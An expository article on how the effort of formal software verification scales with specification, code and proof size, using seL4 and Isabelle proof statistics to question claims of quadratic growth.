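# How formal verification effort scales with specification and system size

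## Specifications, proofs and the measurement of effort

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a program meets its specification, which is a description in a formal language of what the program must do. The implementation is the program's code. The proof is a chain of logical steps, each of which a computer can check, from the definitions to the conclusion that the code meets the specification. It covers every possible input, while testing covers only the inputs that somebody tries.

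Researchers have verified compilers, file systems and operating-system kernels in this way, at considerable cost. The best-documented case is seL4, a small kernel whose correctness proof a team in Sydney completed in 2009. Klein, Andronick and colleagues estimate in *Provably Trustworthy Systems* that it cost about five times as much as good conventional engineering. If verification effort grows in proportion to system size, such a multiple stays roughly constant as systems get larger. If effort grows faster than size, the multiple rises, and at some point verification becomes unaffordable.

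### A sorting function

A function that sorts a list of integers is small enough to specify completely. The example comes from microkerneldude's *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025); microkerneldude is the blog of Gernot Heiser, an operating-systems researcher at UNSW Sydney and a member of the seL4 team. Heiser arrives at five conditions on the output:

1. It is a list of integers.
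2. It is as long as the input.
3. No element is smaller than the one before it.
4. Every element occurs somewhere in the input.
5. Every integer occurs in it exactly as often as in the input.

A function that ignores its input and returns 0, 1, 2 and so on, up to the right length, satisfies the first three conditions. Condition 4 excludes that function, but it still admits the wrong output [0, 0, 1] for the input [1, 0, 1]. The first four conditions do not suffice even when the input contains no repeated numbers, although Heiser suggests they would. For the input [3, 1, 2], the output [1, 1, 1] passes all four. An expert can write a specification that admits behaviour he meant to exclude, even for a function this simple.

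Each strengthening of the specification adds work to the proof, even though the code stays the same. Take insertion sort, which starts with an empty list and inserts the input numbers one at a time, each in its proper place. The proof of condition 3 starts with a lemma (an intermediate theorem) that inserting a number into a sorted list leaves the list sorted. Since the empty list is sorted and every insertion keeps it sorted, the final list is sorted too. "The list built so far is sorted" is an invariant, a property that holds before and after every operation. This argument does not establish which numbers the list contains. Condition 5 therefore needs a second lemma, that an insertion adds one copy of the new number and leaves the count of every other number unchanged, and a second argument that applies this lemma to all the insertions in turn.

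However, the length of a specification is only a rough guide to its strength. Condition 5 implies conditions 2 and 4, so the complete specification could consist of just conditions 1, 3 and 5, making it shorter than the inadequate four-condition version. Many sorting methods also satisfy the same five conditions with programs of very different lengths, and Heiser thinks it very likely that a program's length affects the length of its proof when people write the proof by hand.

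### Interactive proof and automated verification

In an interactive theorem prover, a person writes the steps of a proof as text, called proof script, and the program checks them. The seL4 team used the prover Isabelle/HOL. Heiser (2020) explains in *The seL4 Microkernel* that, although the prover is a large program, only a core of a few tens of thousands of lines has to be correct, because that core checks every proof against the axioms of the logic. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009, *seL4*) chose interactive proof because it works for any property that can be stated in the logic and for systems with an unlimited number of states. The method requires human labour and ingenuity.

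In automated verification the programmer instead writes annotations into the code, such as what must be true when a function starts and when it returns, and which invariants its loops preserve. A solver then searches for most of the proof steps. For insertion sort the programmer would still have to write the five conditions and the invariant, but could hope to leave the two lemmas to the solver. In *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, Klein and colleagues observe that even fully automatic provers need a user to supply invariants, tune settings or reword theorems.

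The boundary between interactive proof and automated verification is blurred. The same paper lists Dafny, a programming language with a built-in solver, among the systems for interactive proof, while Heiser counts a project written in Dafny as automated. Under the definition used here, Dafny is automated. The distinction affects measurement because a "line of proof" in Isabelle is usually a step or part of a step, while in Dafny it is usually an annotation from which the solver works out the steps.

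### The seL4 microkernel

An operating system's kernel runs in the processor's privileged mode, with unrestricted access to the hardware, so an error there can compromise everything else on the machine. A microkernel keeps the privileged part to a minimum and leaves device drivers, file systems and network software to run as ordinary programs, which it isolates from one another. Heiser puts the Linux kernel at about 20 million lines of code and a well-designed microkernel at about 10,000. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) describe the high degree of interdependence between the parts of seL4 as a trade-off for its small size.

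The team described the kernel at three levels of detail. The abstract specification defines what each operation does, but not how. The executable specification adds the data structures and algorithms. A tool translated it into Isabelle from a prototype in the programming language Haskell. The third level is the production kernel, which the team wrote by hand in C for speed. For example, the scheduler decides which thread (a strand of a running program) the processor runs next. In the abstract specification, it may pick any thread that is ready to run, or the idle thread. In the executable specification, it searches a set of queues in order of priority and takes turns among threads of equal priority. The C code performs the same search using pointers and arrays.

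Refinement connects these levels. A detailed description refines a more abstract one if the abstract description allows everything the detailed one can do. The scheduler with priorities refines the scheduler that picks freely, because it always makes a choice that the other could make. To prove refinement for a whole kernel, the team defined when a detailed state *s* and an abstract state *σ* represent the same situation. They then showed that for every step from *s* to a new state *s′*, the abstract system can move from *σ* to some *σ′* that represents the same situation as *s′*. Repeating this argument for each step covers every run of the kernel. The team proved that the executable specification refines the abstract one and that the C code refines the executable specification, so the C code also refines the abstract specification.

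Proving invariants took 80% of the effort in the first refinement proof, and proving the step-by-step correspondence between the two specifications took the rest. For example, the scheduler's queues are lists in which each element points to the next and previous ones. One invariant is that the backward pointers are correct, and the team had to show that every kernel operation preserves it, even those unrelated to scheduling. They proved more than 150 such invariants, many of which depend on one another.

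According to the seL4 Foundation, the team removed the last "sorry", Isabelle's marker for a theorem assumed without a complete proof, on 29 July 2009. The 2009 paper by Klein and colleagues gives these sizes:

| Level | Size in lines | Invariants | Proof that it refines the level above | Effort for that proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | 4,900 | about 75 | none | none |
| Executable specification | 13,000 (from 5,700 of Haskell) | about 80 | 110,000 lines | 8 person-years |
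| C code | 8,700 (15,000 after import into Isabelle) | 0 | 55,000 lines | under 3 person-years |

A person-year is the work of one person for one year. The C stage took less effort because the executable specification already contained most of the design, and the team had designed the method so that they did not have to prove any invariants again at the C level. The theorem assumes that the compiler, the hardware and 600 lines of assembly code are correct, and it does not cover the code that starts the kernel. Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*, a page by the research group behind seL4, therefore gives the size of the verified part as 7,500 lines of C.

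### Two sets of figures for one proof

Many accounts summarise the project as 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years. Heiser objects to this summary in his microkerneldude post and instead gives 165,000 handwritten lines and 11 person-years. Both pairs of numbers come from the 2009 paper but differ in what they include.

The 165,000 lines are the two refinement proofs in the table. The larger total also includes the general framework, the libraries and automatically generated proofs. Heiser mentions only the generated proofs, but people presumably wrote some of the framework and libraries by hand too, so 165,000 is better understood as the size of the kernel-specific proof than as the total written by hand. About 9 of the 20 person-years went into tools, proof automation and libraries that later projects could reuse, and 11 into the proof about seL4. The relevant figure is therefore 20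 person-years for a team starting without such tools and 11 for a team that already has them. The seL4 team expected that a second kernel of the same kind, verified with the same methods, would take 6 person-years.

Other sources give different figures for the same proof. *Experience Report* (Klein, Derrin and Elphinstone, 2009) gives more than 150,000 lines. The *Proof Statistics* page gives 25 person-years because it includes design, documentation and programming. It also describes all 200,000 lines as manually written, which the 2009 paper contradicts. *seL4* (Heiser, 2026) pairs 11 person-years with 200,000 lines because it excludes the reusable frameworks from the effort but not from the proof. Apparent productivity depends on which figures are paired. It is 10,000 lines per person-year for 200,000 lines in 20 person-years, 15,000 for 165,000 lines in 11, and about 18,000 for Heiser's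 200,000 lines in 11.

The proofs have also grown since 2009. The seL4 Foundation's *Fact Sheet* now gives 1.3 million lines of proof, although the kernel still has 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code. Much of the increase comes from further theorems, such as those on confidentiality, and from support for more types of processor. As with the later conditions on the sorting function, people proved more about code of much the same size. Dividing the lines of proof today by the lines of code in 2009 would therefore mix the original verification with this later work.

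### Linear and quadratic growth

Cost grows linearly with size if doubling the size doubles the cost. It grows quadratically if doubling the size multiplies the cost by four. With both costs set to 1 at the start, the two develop as follows:

| Doublings | Size | Linear cost | Quadratic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 64 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 256 |
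| 10 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1,048,576 |

Effort may grow as size to some power *p*, the scaling exponent, which is 1 for linear growth, 2 for quadratic growth, and can also fall in between. With *p* = 1.5, each doubling of size multiplies the effort by about 2.8.

The exponent determines how effort grows as systems become large, but not how much effort a given project takes. If one method takes 100*n* units of effort and another takes *n*² for a system of size *n*, the quadratic method takes less effort until *n* reaches 100. Real projects also require some fixed effort and some proportional to size, which together can outweigh a quadratic part while the system is small. Heiser makes this point about the smallest systems he compares. Data from small systems alone may therefore not reveal quadratic growth that would dominate in large ones.

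Researchers commonly measure how well a curve fits a set of data with R², the share of the variation in the data that the curve accounts for. Suppose we use the average proof size in a collection to predict the size of every proof, and the squared errors add up to 1,000. If a fitted curve reduces that sum to 100, it accounts for nine tenths of the variation, so R² is 0.9. An R² of 1 means that every point lies on the curve, and an R² of 0 means that the curve predicts no better than the average.

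A high R² does not establish that the fitted curve has the right shape. For example, a straight line fitted to the squares of the numbers from 1 to 10 has an R² of 0.95, even though the data are exactly quadratic. Distinguishing linear from quadratic growth requires comparing the two fits on the same data, preferably over a wide range of sizes.

### Specification size, code size, proof size and effort

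Claims about scaling can concern any of four quantities: the size of the specification, the size of the code, the size of the proof, and the effort in person-years. *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, by Klein and colleagues, brings together separate studies of how these relate within seL4. The length of the specification for each kernel operation rose linearly with the length of the C code behind it. Effort rose linearly with proof size, which rose with the square of the size of the statement proved. Together, these results suggest that effort grows with the square of specification size, though Klein and colleagues draw that inference with caution.

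Their caution concerns how the studies' results connect. The study of kernel operations measured specification size in lines of Isabelle text, while the study that found the quadratic relation counted the distinct definitions that a lemma's statement involves. The authors write that nobody had yet shown the two measures to correlate. The effort records covered whole proofs and specifications rather than single operations or lemmas, so the three studies did not measure the same objects.

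The 2009 totals cannot determine the exponent either, because they give only one value for each quantity, and curves with any exponent can pass through a single point. Estimating an exponent takes many measurements at different sizes, either from the thousands of lemmas inside a development such as seL4 or from separate projects. Separate projects differ in their tools, their teams' experience and how much the teams set out to prove, which is one reason researchers dispute comparisons based on the ratio of proof to code.

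## Lemma statistics: proof size against statement size

In *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification*, Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015) looked for a number that a project manager could compute early to indicate how large a proof would become. They measured 15,018 lemmas from large proof developments, with about 215,000 lines of proof, and reported a consistent quadratic relationship between the size of a lemma's statement and the size of its proof. This agreed with an earlier guess by Cock and colleagues that the total effort of the seL4 proof was quadratic in the size of the kernel. Matichuk's doctoral thesis, *Automation for Proof Engineering* (2018), gives the definitions and results in more detail.

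The lemmas come from six Isabelle developments. Four are part of seL4, and the other two come from the Archive of Formal Proofs, an online library of work contributed by Isabelle users.

| Development | What it proves | Lemmas | Proof size of the top-level theorem, in lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| AInvs | seL4's abstract specification preserves its invariants | 2,790 | 32,214 |
| Refine | seL4's executable specification refines the abstract one | 4,143 | 67,856 |
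| Access | seL4 limits what each kernel call can change (integrity) | 724 | 8,116 |
| InfoFlow | seL4 limits what each kernel call can reveal (confidentiality) | 1,665 | 19,579 |
| JinjaThreads | type safety and a correct compiler for a Java-like language | 5,215 | 39,821 |
| SATSolverVerification | several SAT solvers are correct | 481 | 21,788 |

The top-level theorem is the final result that the other lemmas lead to. A SAT solver is a program that decides whether a logical formula is true for some choice of true and false values for its variables. The study did not include the refinement proof for seL4's C code.

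### Proof size

A small example from the thesis illustrates how the study measured proofs and statements. An earlier development has defined two propositions, A and B. A new development defines two more:

- C means that A is false or B is false.
- E means that exactly one of B and C is true.

The new development then proves two lemmas. Lemma 1 states that if E is true, then A is true or B is false. If B is true, E makes C false, and C is false only when A and B are both true, so A must be true. Lemma 2 states that if E and B are true, then A is true. Lemma 1 takes 11 lines in Isabelle, including its statement, when the proof is written out in small steps. Lemma 2 takes 3 lines because its proof only cites Lemma 1.

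The proof size of a lemma is the number of lines needed to state and prove it and every lemma it depends on in the same development. Lemma 1 has a proof size of 11, and Lemma 2 has a proof size of 3 + 11 = 14. A lemma that several others rely on is counted only once. Matichuk includes dependencies because the length of a single proof varies too much with its author's style. Without them, a final theorem whose short proof cites thousands of lines of earlier work would also look trivial.

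Proof size does not count lemmas from earlier developments. For example, Refine builds on AInvs, but its proof sizes include no lines from AInvs. The measure also leaves out definitions, as well as facts that Isabelle proves automatically, such as the termination of many recursive functions.

### Statement size

In Isabelle, a constant is a named concept such as a function, an invariant, a data structure or the connective "or". The raw statement size of a lemma is the number of distinct constants needed to state it, counted through all their definitions. Suppose A has size 100 and B has size 200, with no constants in common. The new definitions and lemmas then have these sizes:

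- C has size 303: 1 for C itself, 100 for A, 200 for B, and 1 each for "not" and "or".
- E has size 305: 1 for E itself, 1 for "exactly one of" and 303 for C. B adds nothing because C already includes it.
- Lemma 1 has size 306: 305 for E and 1 for "if ... then".
- Lemma 2 has size 307: 305 for E, 1 for "if ... then" and 1 for "and". The thesis gives 306, apparently because it overlooks the "and".

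Anyone can compute the raw size of a statement once the definitions exist, before the proof begins. Unlike proof size, raw size includes constants from earlier developments. Matichuk found it necessary to include them for seL4, where most proofs about the abstract specification follow its structure and take on its complexity, even if a separate development defines the specification.

### Over-specified lemmas

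For each development, the study fitted a quadratic curve, ax² + bx + c, that gives proof size in terms of statement size x. With raw statement sizes, R² was between 0.724 and 0.845 for AInvs, Refine, Access and SATSolverVerification, 0.457 for JinjaThreads, and 0.154 for InfoFlow.

The raw curve for InfoFlow has a negative quadratic coefficient (−0.0003736), so the fitted proof size rises more slowly as statements get larger. For the top-level theorem, which has a raw size of 2,029, the curve gives about 2,000 lines, a tenth of the actual proof size.

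Matichuk traced the poor fit to a cluster of lemmas with statement sizes of about 2,000 and very short proofs. These lemmas mention the entire abstract specification of seL4 but state a general property that has little to do with it. He calls such lemmas over-specified. For example, "1 is odd" is less general than "2n + 1 is odd". Proof writers often leave lemmas over-specified because generalising a lemma they will use only once is not worth the time. The more specific wording can also be easier for Isabelle's automatic tools to handle.

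The study therefore introduced the idealised statement size, which is the raw size without the constants whose definitions the proof never uses. For example, the statement "C is false or C is true" has a raw size of 303, because "not" and "or" already appear in the definition of C and are not counted again. (The thesis counts them twice and gets 305.) A single axiom proves the statement whatever C means, so a variable could replace C. This leaves only "not" and "or", giving an idealised size of 2.

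No algorithm can find the most general form of every lemma, so Matichuk approximated it from the finished proof. If the proof never uses the equation that defines a constant, that constant does not count. The fits improved in all six developments:

| Development | R², raw | R², idealised | Curve for idealised size x |
|---|---|---|---|
| AInvs | 0.845 | 0.937 | 0.04325x² − 4.399x + 100.4 |
| Refine | 0.724 | 0.799 | 0.01737x² + 2.365x |
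| Access | 0.735 | 0.889 | 0.006039x² − 0.915x + 57.36 |
| InfoFlow | 0.154 | 0.730 | 0.007893x² − 3.652x + 260.4 |
| JinjaThreads | 0.457 | 0.694 | 0.1166x² − 16.04x + 281 |
| SATSolverVerification | 0.798 | 0.802 | 4.123x² − 77.52x + 223.7 |

The thesis at one point gives the range of the idealised R² as 0.73 to 0.937, but its own results put JinjaThreads at 0.694.

In AInvs, the idealised measure exposed over-specification that was not visible in the raw data. The abstract specification includes optional deterministic versions of some operations. No proof in AInvs uses them, but they add to the raw size of every lemma that mentions the specification. Leaving out unused constants reduces the size of the top-level theorem from 1,292 to 949. Matichuk and his co-authors did not examine the outliers in the two archive developments because they did not know those proofs well enough.

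### The shape of the curves

Doubling the statement size does not multiply the proof size by exactly four on these curves, because their linear and constant terms matter too. Three of the idealised curves give the following proof sizes in lines:

| Idealised statement size | AInvs | Refine | JinjaThreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93 | 410 | −157 |
| 200 | 951 | 1,168 | 1,737 |
| 400 | 5,261 | 3,725 | 12,521 |
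| 800 | 24,261 | 13,009 | beyond the top-level theorem |

When statement size doubles from 400 to 800, proof size grows by a factor of 4.6 in AInvs and 3.5 in Refine, which correspond to scaling exponents of about 2.2 and 1.8. In JinjaThreads, doubling statement size from 200 to 400 multiplies proof size by 7. As statements get larger, the factor per doubling approaches four on all the curves, but this is true of any quadratic curve, regardless of the data. The JinjaThreads curve also gives a negative number of lines for sizes between about 21 and 117, so it cannot describe these smaller lemmas.

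Matichuk also tried linear, exponential and cubic curves. He reports that the linear and exponential curves clearly did not fit and had extremely low R² values, but he does not give the values. They would be useful because a straight line can fit quadratic data closely, as the squares from 1 to 10 showed. The cubic curve increased R² only marginally and had an extremely small leading coefficient. He took both results as evidence that the relationship is quadratic.

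The marginal gain in R² supports this conclusion, but the small coefficient is weak evidence on its own. The coefficient multiplies the cube of the statement size, which for the top-level theorem of Refine is 1,746³, or about 5.3 billion. Even a coefficient of 0.00001 would contribute about 53,000 lines, most of that proof's length. A more direct test would fit a curve of the form kxᵖ and estimate p from the data. The thesis does not mention such a fit, so the evidence favours a quadratic over the other shapes tried but does not show how far the exponent could be from 2.

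R² also summarises thousands of lemmas at once, while the cost of a whole verification depends on the top-level theorem. Here is what the idealised curves give for that theorem in each development:

| Development | Idealised size of the top-level theorem | Lines according to the curve | Actual lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| AInvs | 949 | 34,900 | 32,214 |
| Refine | 1,746 | 57,100 | 67,856 |
| Access | 1,083 | 6,100 | 8,116 |
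| InfoFlow | 1,323 | 9,200 | 19,579 |
| JinjaThreads | 453 | 16,900 | 39,821 |
| SATSolverVerification | 57 | 9,200 | 21,788 |

The curve's estimate of the top-level theorem's proof size is within 10% of the true value for AInvs, but less than half the true value for InfoFlow, JinjaThreads and SATSolverVerification. These errors occur even though the curve was fitted to data that included the top-level theorem. A manager estimating the size of a new proof would not have that data point.

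### The wider archive

The six developments were large software verification projects, and four of them concerned the same kernel. *Mining the Archive of Formal Proofs*, by Blanchette, Haslbeck, Matichuk and colleagues, applied the same analysis to the whole archive as it stood in April 2015. The archive then held 215 contributions, with 64,497 lemmas and about a million lines of definitions and proofs. About two thirds of the contributions dealt with computer science.

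With idealised sizes, R² was above 0.7 in 50 articles and between 0.5 and 0.7 in another 50. In the remaining articles, roughly half of the archive, R² was below 0.5 or there were too few lemmas for a fit. The best fits came mainly from software verification articles, including JinjaThreads, SATSolverVerification and DiskPaxos.

The authors also looked closely at three of the largest articles:

| Article | R², raw | R², idealised | Quadratic coefficient, idealised |
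|---|---|---|---|
| JinjaThreads | 0.346 | 0.712 | 0.12 |
| Group-Ring-Module | 0.487 | 0.622 | 2.26 |
| Psi_Calculi | 0.349 | 0.431 | 4.87 |

Blanchette and colleagues attribute the partial fit of Group-Ring-Module to the hierarchical nature of its proofs. The measure fails for Psi_Calculi because each lemma mentions the definition of the formalised language's semantics, which is so large that it dominates the size of the statement. Most lemmas therefore have an idealised size of about 60, whether their proofs are long or short, so statement size cannot be used to predict the size of their proofs.

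The curve for JinjaThreads has coefficients of 0.12, 16.48 and 283.49, close to those in the thesis, but its linear term is probably negative. The thesis has a negative linear term for the same article, and the data for Psi_Calculi also point to negative linear terms. With a positive one, the Psi_Calculi curve would give about 30,000 lines at size 60, while the plotted proofs reach only about 20,000. A negative term for JinjaThreads means that doubling the size from 200 to 400 multiplies proof size by about 7 here too. If the term is positive, the curve gives about 3,130, 8,380 and 26,080 lines at sizes 100, 200 and 400, so successive doublings multiply proof size by only 2.7 and 3.1.

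Even among the articles with the best fits, the quadratic coefficient ranged from 0.07 to 21.29. For a statement of size 50, the quadratic term alone would contribute 175 lines with the lowest coefficient and about 53,000 with the highest. Blanchette and colleagues conclude that statement size alone cannot predict proof size. They suggest a measure that combines it with the subject of the proof and the logical complexity of the statement.

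They also summarise the relationship as quadratic in about half of the articles, meaning those with an R² above 0.5. But they report only quadratic fits for the archive, with no linear fits for comparison, so the R² values don't establish that the relationship is quadratic rather than linear.

### Problems with the measures

The idealised size is available only after the proof is finished, so it cannot serve as the early indicator the study was meant to find. Matichuk acknowledges this and presents the measure as a way to explain the relationship between statements and proofs. Managers would have to use the raw size, which fits less well and, in InfoFlow, gives a misleading curve.

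The idealised size also depends on the proof whose length it is meant to explain. With its one-line proof, the statement "C is false or C is true" has an idealised size of 2. A clumsier proof could expand the definitions of C, A, B and everything they rest on, then check each case. That proof would be much longer, and it would raise the statement's idealised size to 303. A longer proof has more opportunity to use definitions, so some of the correlation may come from how the study measured size.

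This effect cannot account for the whole result, because the raw size does not depend on the proof and four of the six developments have a raw R² above 0.7. The effect does make the improvement from raw to idealised sizes harder to interpret, since removing irrelevant constants and letting proof length influence statement size could both raise R². Matichuk inspected the outliers in InfoFlow and established that removing irrelevant constants raised R² there, but the study does not separate the two causes in the other developments.

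The measurements also overlap. If 100 lemmas rely on one lemma with a proof size of 5,000 lines, all 100 proof sizes include those same lines. Their statements often share large definitions too. The 4,143 lemmas in Refine therefore provide much less information than 4,143 separate proofs would, and a statistical test that treated them as independent would overstate the certainty of the result.

Because the sizes are cumulative, a quadratic relationship does not imply that individual proofs become quadratically longer. Suppose a development adds one constant and one lemma at each step, and the lemma at step n mentions all n constants and relies on all the earlier lemmas. If every lemma needs 10 lines of its own, the proof size at step n is 10n, which is linear. If the lemma at step n needs n lines of its own, the proof size is 1 + 2 + ... + n = n(n + 1)/2, which is quadratic even though the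 individual proofs grow only linearly. The total is still the right measure of the effort required for a whole verification.

### Why no general formula exists

Matichuk states that no formula can predict proof size from statement size in every case. Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. It takes one line to state, but mathematicians needed more than 350 years to prove it. The same problem arises in software, because a short program could assert that aⁿ + bⁿ differs from cⁿ for all such inputs. If its integers can be arbitrarily large, verifying that program is at least as hard as proving the theorem.

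The opposite case is a program with 100,000 lines of complicated code whose main function returns immediately without calling any of it. If that is the intended behaviour, the program is trivial to verify, although any measure of size would suggest a large effort.

He replies that real software rarely resembles either example. People must be able to convince themselves informally that a program works, so verifying it seldom requires solving a deep mathematical problem. Most of the work is checking each desired property against the whole structure of the program, and he thinks this regularity makes data from completed projects informative about future ones. The reply is plausible for systems such as seL4, and the better fits for software verification in the archive are consistent with it. It also limits the claim to proofs that are mostly routine work.

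Both studies used Isabelle, so it is unclear how much of the pattern is specific to that prover. The definitions do not depend on Isabelle, since other interactive theorem provers also have named constants and lemmas that rely on one another. Other provers also have suitable material. For example, Aspinall and Kaliszyk describe a formalisation in Mizar, with 2,566 theorems and 124,628 lines of proof, of a book on lattices, a topic in algebra. But automatic tools differ between provers, and a tool that proves in one line what takes 20 elsewhere could change the shape of the curve as well as its height.

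### From lemmas to whole systems

The lemma results matter for the effort of verifying large systems only if they also apply to complete specifications. Heiser applies them this way in the microkerneldude post, writing that proof size should grow with the square of specification size. Matichuk does the same and extends the claim from proof size to effort, as Klein and colleagues do in *Provably Trustworthy Systems*.

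Smaller lemmas might reasonably stand in for the verification of smaller systems, because the top-level theorem of a development is itself a lemma with a statement size and a proof size, and the lemmas leading up to it cover parts of the same specification.

Lemmas within one development share definitions, tools and authors, but separate systems may not. The top-level theorems allow a rough check of whether the quadratic relation holds across systems. The idealised statement size is 57 for SATSolverVerification and 1,746 for Refine, about 31 times as large. If both followed the same purely quadratic law, the proof for Refine would be more than 900 times as long, but it is only about 3 times as long. Access, with a statement size of 1,083, has the shortest proof of the six.

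This comparison is not a fair test of growth between systems either, because the subjects differ greatly and Refine, Access and InfoFlow use lemmas from earlier seL4 proofs without having to prove them again. It does show that the quadratic pattern within each development does not hold across the six. *Proof Engineering*, the abstract of a 2015 talk by Klein, one of the study's co-authors, describes the statistical results as preliminary and predicting effort as an open problem.

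Matichuk nevertheless extrapolates from the result to larger systems. He notes that seL4 has about 10,000 lines of code and that its related developments contain more than 500,000 lines of proof in total. For a system with 100,000 lines of code, he expects quadratic growth to bring the proof into the tens of millions of lines. If growth were exactly quadratic, ten times the code would require 100 times the proof, or about 50 million lines.

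The calculation holds only if statement size grows linearly with lines of code, which he argues for but did not measure, and if the quadratic coefficient stays the same for the larger system. Even among the four seL4 developments, which used the same kernel and prover, the largest idealised coefficient is seven times the smallest.

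## Project records: effort, code size and the cost of change

The lemma studies relate proof length to the size of the statement being proved. A project manager also needs to know how much specification a given amount of code requires and how many weeks a given amount of proof takes. The seL4 team studied both using the project's records.

### Code size and specification size

Staples, Kolanski and colleagues (2013), in *Formal specifications better than function points for code sizing*, measured the size of each seL4 system call (a request that a program makes to the kernel) in four ways. They counted lines in the abstract specification, the executable specification and the C code, including only the parts that the call can reach. They also counted COSMIC function points, an international standard measure of software size based on requirements. seL4 has no requirements document, so they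 took these counts from its user manual.

| Measures compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Executable specification and C code | 0.95 |
| Abstract specification and C code | 0.92 |
| Abstract and executable specification | 0.89 |
| Function points and abstract specification | 0.31 |
| Function points and C code | 0.19 |
| Function points and executable specification | 0.15 |

A correlation of 1 means two measures rise together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. None of the three correlations with function points is statistically significant.

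Function points do badly partly because they take little account of complicated algorithms. Several system calls use one large recursive function that deletes kernel objects, so these calls have a lot of code but few function points. When the researchers removed this function and one outlier, the correlation with the abstract specification rose only to 0.37. None of the researchers was a certified function point counter, and this was their first count, though they trained for it and ran a pilot.

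The deletion function also makes the strong correlations harder to interpret. Its full length is counted in both the specification and the code of every call that uses it. If the calls fall into a long group that uses the function and a short group that doesn't, specification size and code size will correlate strongly regardless of how they relate within each group.

Two of the three strong correlations, those involving the abstract specification, are labelled rho, which usually denotes a rank correlation. A rank correlation compares only the order of the values, so it equals 1 for any curve that always rises, including a quadratic one. *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, by Klein and colleagues, nevertheless describes all three relationships as linear. The best support for this is the correlation of 0.95 between the executable specification and the C code. But the team wrote the C code to follow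 the executable specification closely, so a project that develops the two independently might find a weaker correlation.

### Proof size and working time

The second study, *Productivity for proof engineering* (Staples, Jeffery and colleagues, 2014), compared size and effort for nine projects connected with seL4, of which six are proofs and three are specifications. Three of the nine involve capDL, a language that describes a system by its capabilities, the tokens that give programs the right to use kernel objects.

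| Project | Thousands of lines | Person-weeks | Weeks per thousand lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executable specification refines abstract one | 96.6 | 368 | 3.8 |
| C code refines executable specification | 53.3 | 138 | 2.6 |
| Confidentiality | 27.1 | 75.9 | 2.8 |
| Abstract specification refines capDL specification | 20.4 | 66 | 3.2 |
| Integrity | 7.1 | 28.5 | 4.0 |
| Executable specification, with Haskell prototype | 6.0 | 92 | 15.3 |
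| Abstract specification | 4.9 | 15.3 | 3.1 |
| capDL specification | 2.1 | 27.5 | 12.9 |
| Link between capDL and access policies | 0.9 | 11.3 | 13.3 |

The sizes leave out comments and blank lines, which is why the largest proof is shorter here than the 110,000 lines given in 2009.

The researchers fitted a straight line, effort = 9.98 + 3.35 × size (R² = 0.914), with effort in person-weeks and size in thousands of lines. A project therefore takes about ten person-weeks plus a little over three for every thousand lines. The fixed ten weeks help to explain why the smallest projects seem to take so much effort per line. The executable specification's effort is high for a different reason, since its 92 weeks are the two person-years that the team spent on the Haskell prototype.

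With only nine points, a high R² does not establish that the relationship is linear. Replacing the linear term with a squared one gives a best fit of about 38 + 0.035 × size², with an R² of 0.954 on the same data. This curve fits small projects badly, giving 38 weeks for a proof that took 11, but its R² is still high because the largest project dominates the calculation. A straight line through the other eight projects has a slope of only 2.1 weeks per thousand lines and an R² of 0.73. It predicts 228 weeks for the largest proof, which took 368. Harder material is a more likely reason for this gap than size, since the largest proof includes most of the kernel's invariants.

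The quality of the effort data varies too. Klein explains that the researchers reconstructed effort by hand from repository logs, meeting notes and progress reports. Klein and colleagues report in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* that, for the integrity, confidentiality and capDL work, the researchers went through every contributor's time week by week. The figures for the original verification are rough estimates. To convert them to person-weeks, Staples and colleagues assumed 46 working weeks a year, so 8 person-years became 368 weeks and "less than 3" became 138. The two projects with the most influence on the fitted line are therefore among those with the least precise data.

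For the five projects with individual records, the researchers also compared effort with size across 24 individual contributions and found an R² of 0.93. They measured size by adding up every change a person made to the repository, because final size means little for one person's share of a joint proof. A passage rewritten three times counts each time but appears only once in the finished proof. This difference helps to explain why the two fitted lines have markedly different coefficients, as Klein and colleagues note in *Provably Trustworthy Systems*. A manager cannot use the rate fitted to changes to predict effort from final proof size without knowing how much rewriting to expect.

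The 24 contributions took about 209 person-weeks in total, an average of less than nine each. Unsurprisingly, people in these contributions who worked longer on a proof changed proportionately more lines. The data cannot show whether productivity falls once a proof reaches hundreds of thousands of lines.

Staples and colleagues also looked for other influences on effort. Two managers rated each project's difficulty and schedule pressure. They found weak evidence that difficulty and team size increased effort and that schedule pressure reduced it, but none of these effects was statistically significant. The study also found no evidence that individuals with more years of experience needed less time.

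### From code to effort in three steps

The inference that effort is quadratic combines these two studies with the lemma statistics. Let C be the size of the code, S the size of the specification, P the size of the proof and E the effort. The three results are then:

1. S = aC: specification size is proportional to code size.
2. P = bS²: proof size grows with the square of specification size.
3. E = f + dP: effort consists of a fixed part and a part proportional to proof size.

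Substituting each into the next gives E = f + a²bd × C². Doubling the code therefore doubles the specification and quadruples both the proof and the variable part of the effort. Klein and colleagues present this as an indication that needs more work, partly because the three studies measured different things. They suggest that a new project could record which proofs each engineer works on, so that researchers could calculate the effort for each system call. The seL4 records are not detailed enough for this.

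A rough direct test is possible, however, because three of the proofs appear in both the lemma study and the effort study. The lemma study gives the idealised size of each top-level statement, and the effort study gives the weeks. If we set the coefficient so that a pure square law fits the integrity proof exactly, it gives these predictions for the other two:

| Proof | Idealised statement size | Predicted weeks | Recorded weeks |
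|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity | 1,083 | 28.5 | 28.5 |
| Confidentiality | 1,323 | 43 | 76 |
| Executable specification refines abstract one | 1,746 | 74 | 368 |

The recorded effort rises far more steeply than the square of statement size. The true exponent is not necessarily higher than 2, because the three theorems differ in kind and their proofs reuse earlier work. But b does vary within the seL4 project, even though the same group wrote all three proofs about the same kernel in the same prover.

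Klein and colleagues accept that a coefficient from one proof cannot serve directly as a prediction for another. They propose starting from a previous project's value and correcting it as the new proof progresses.

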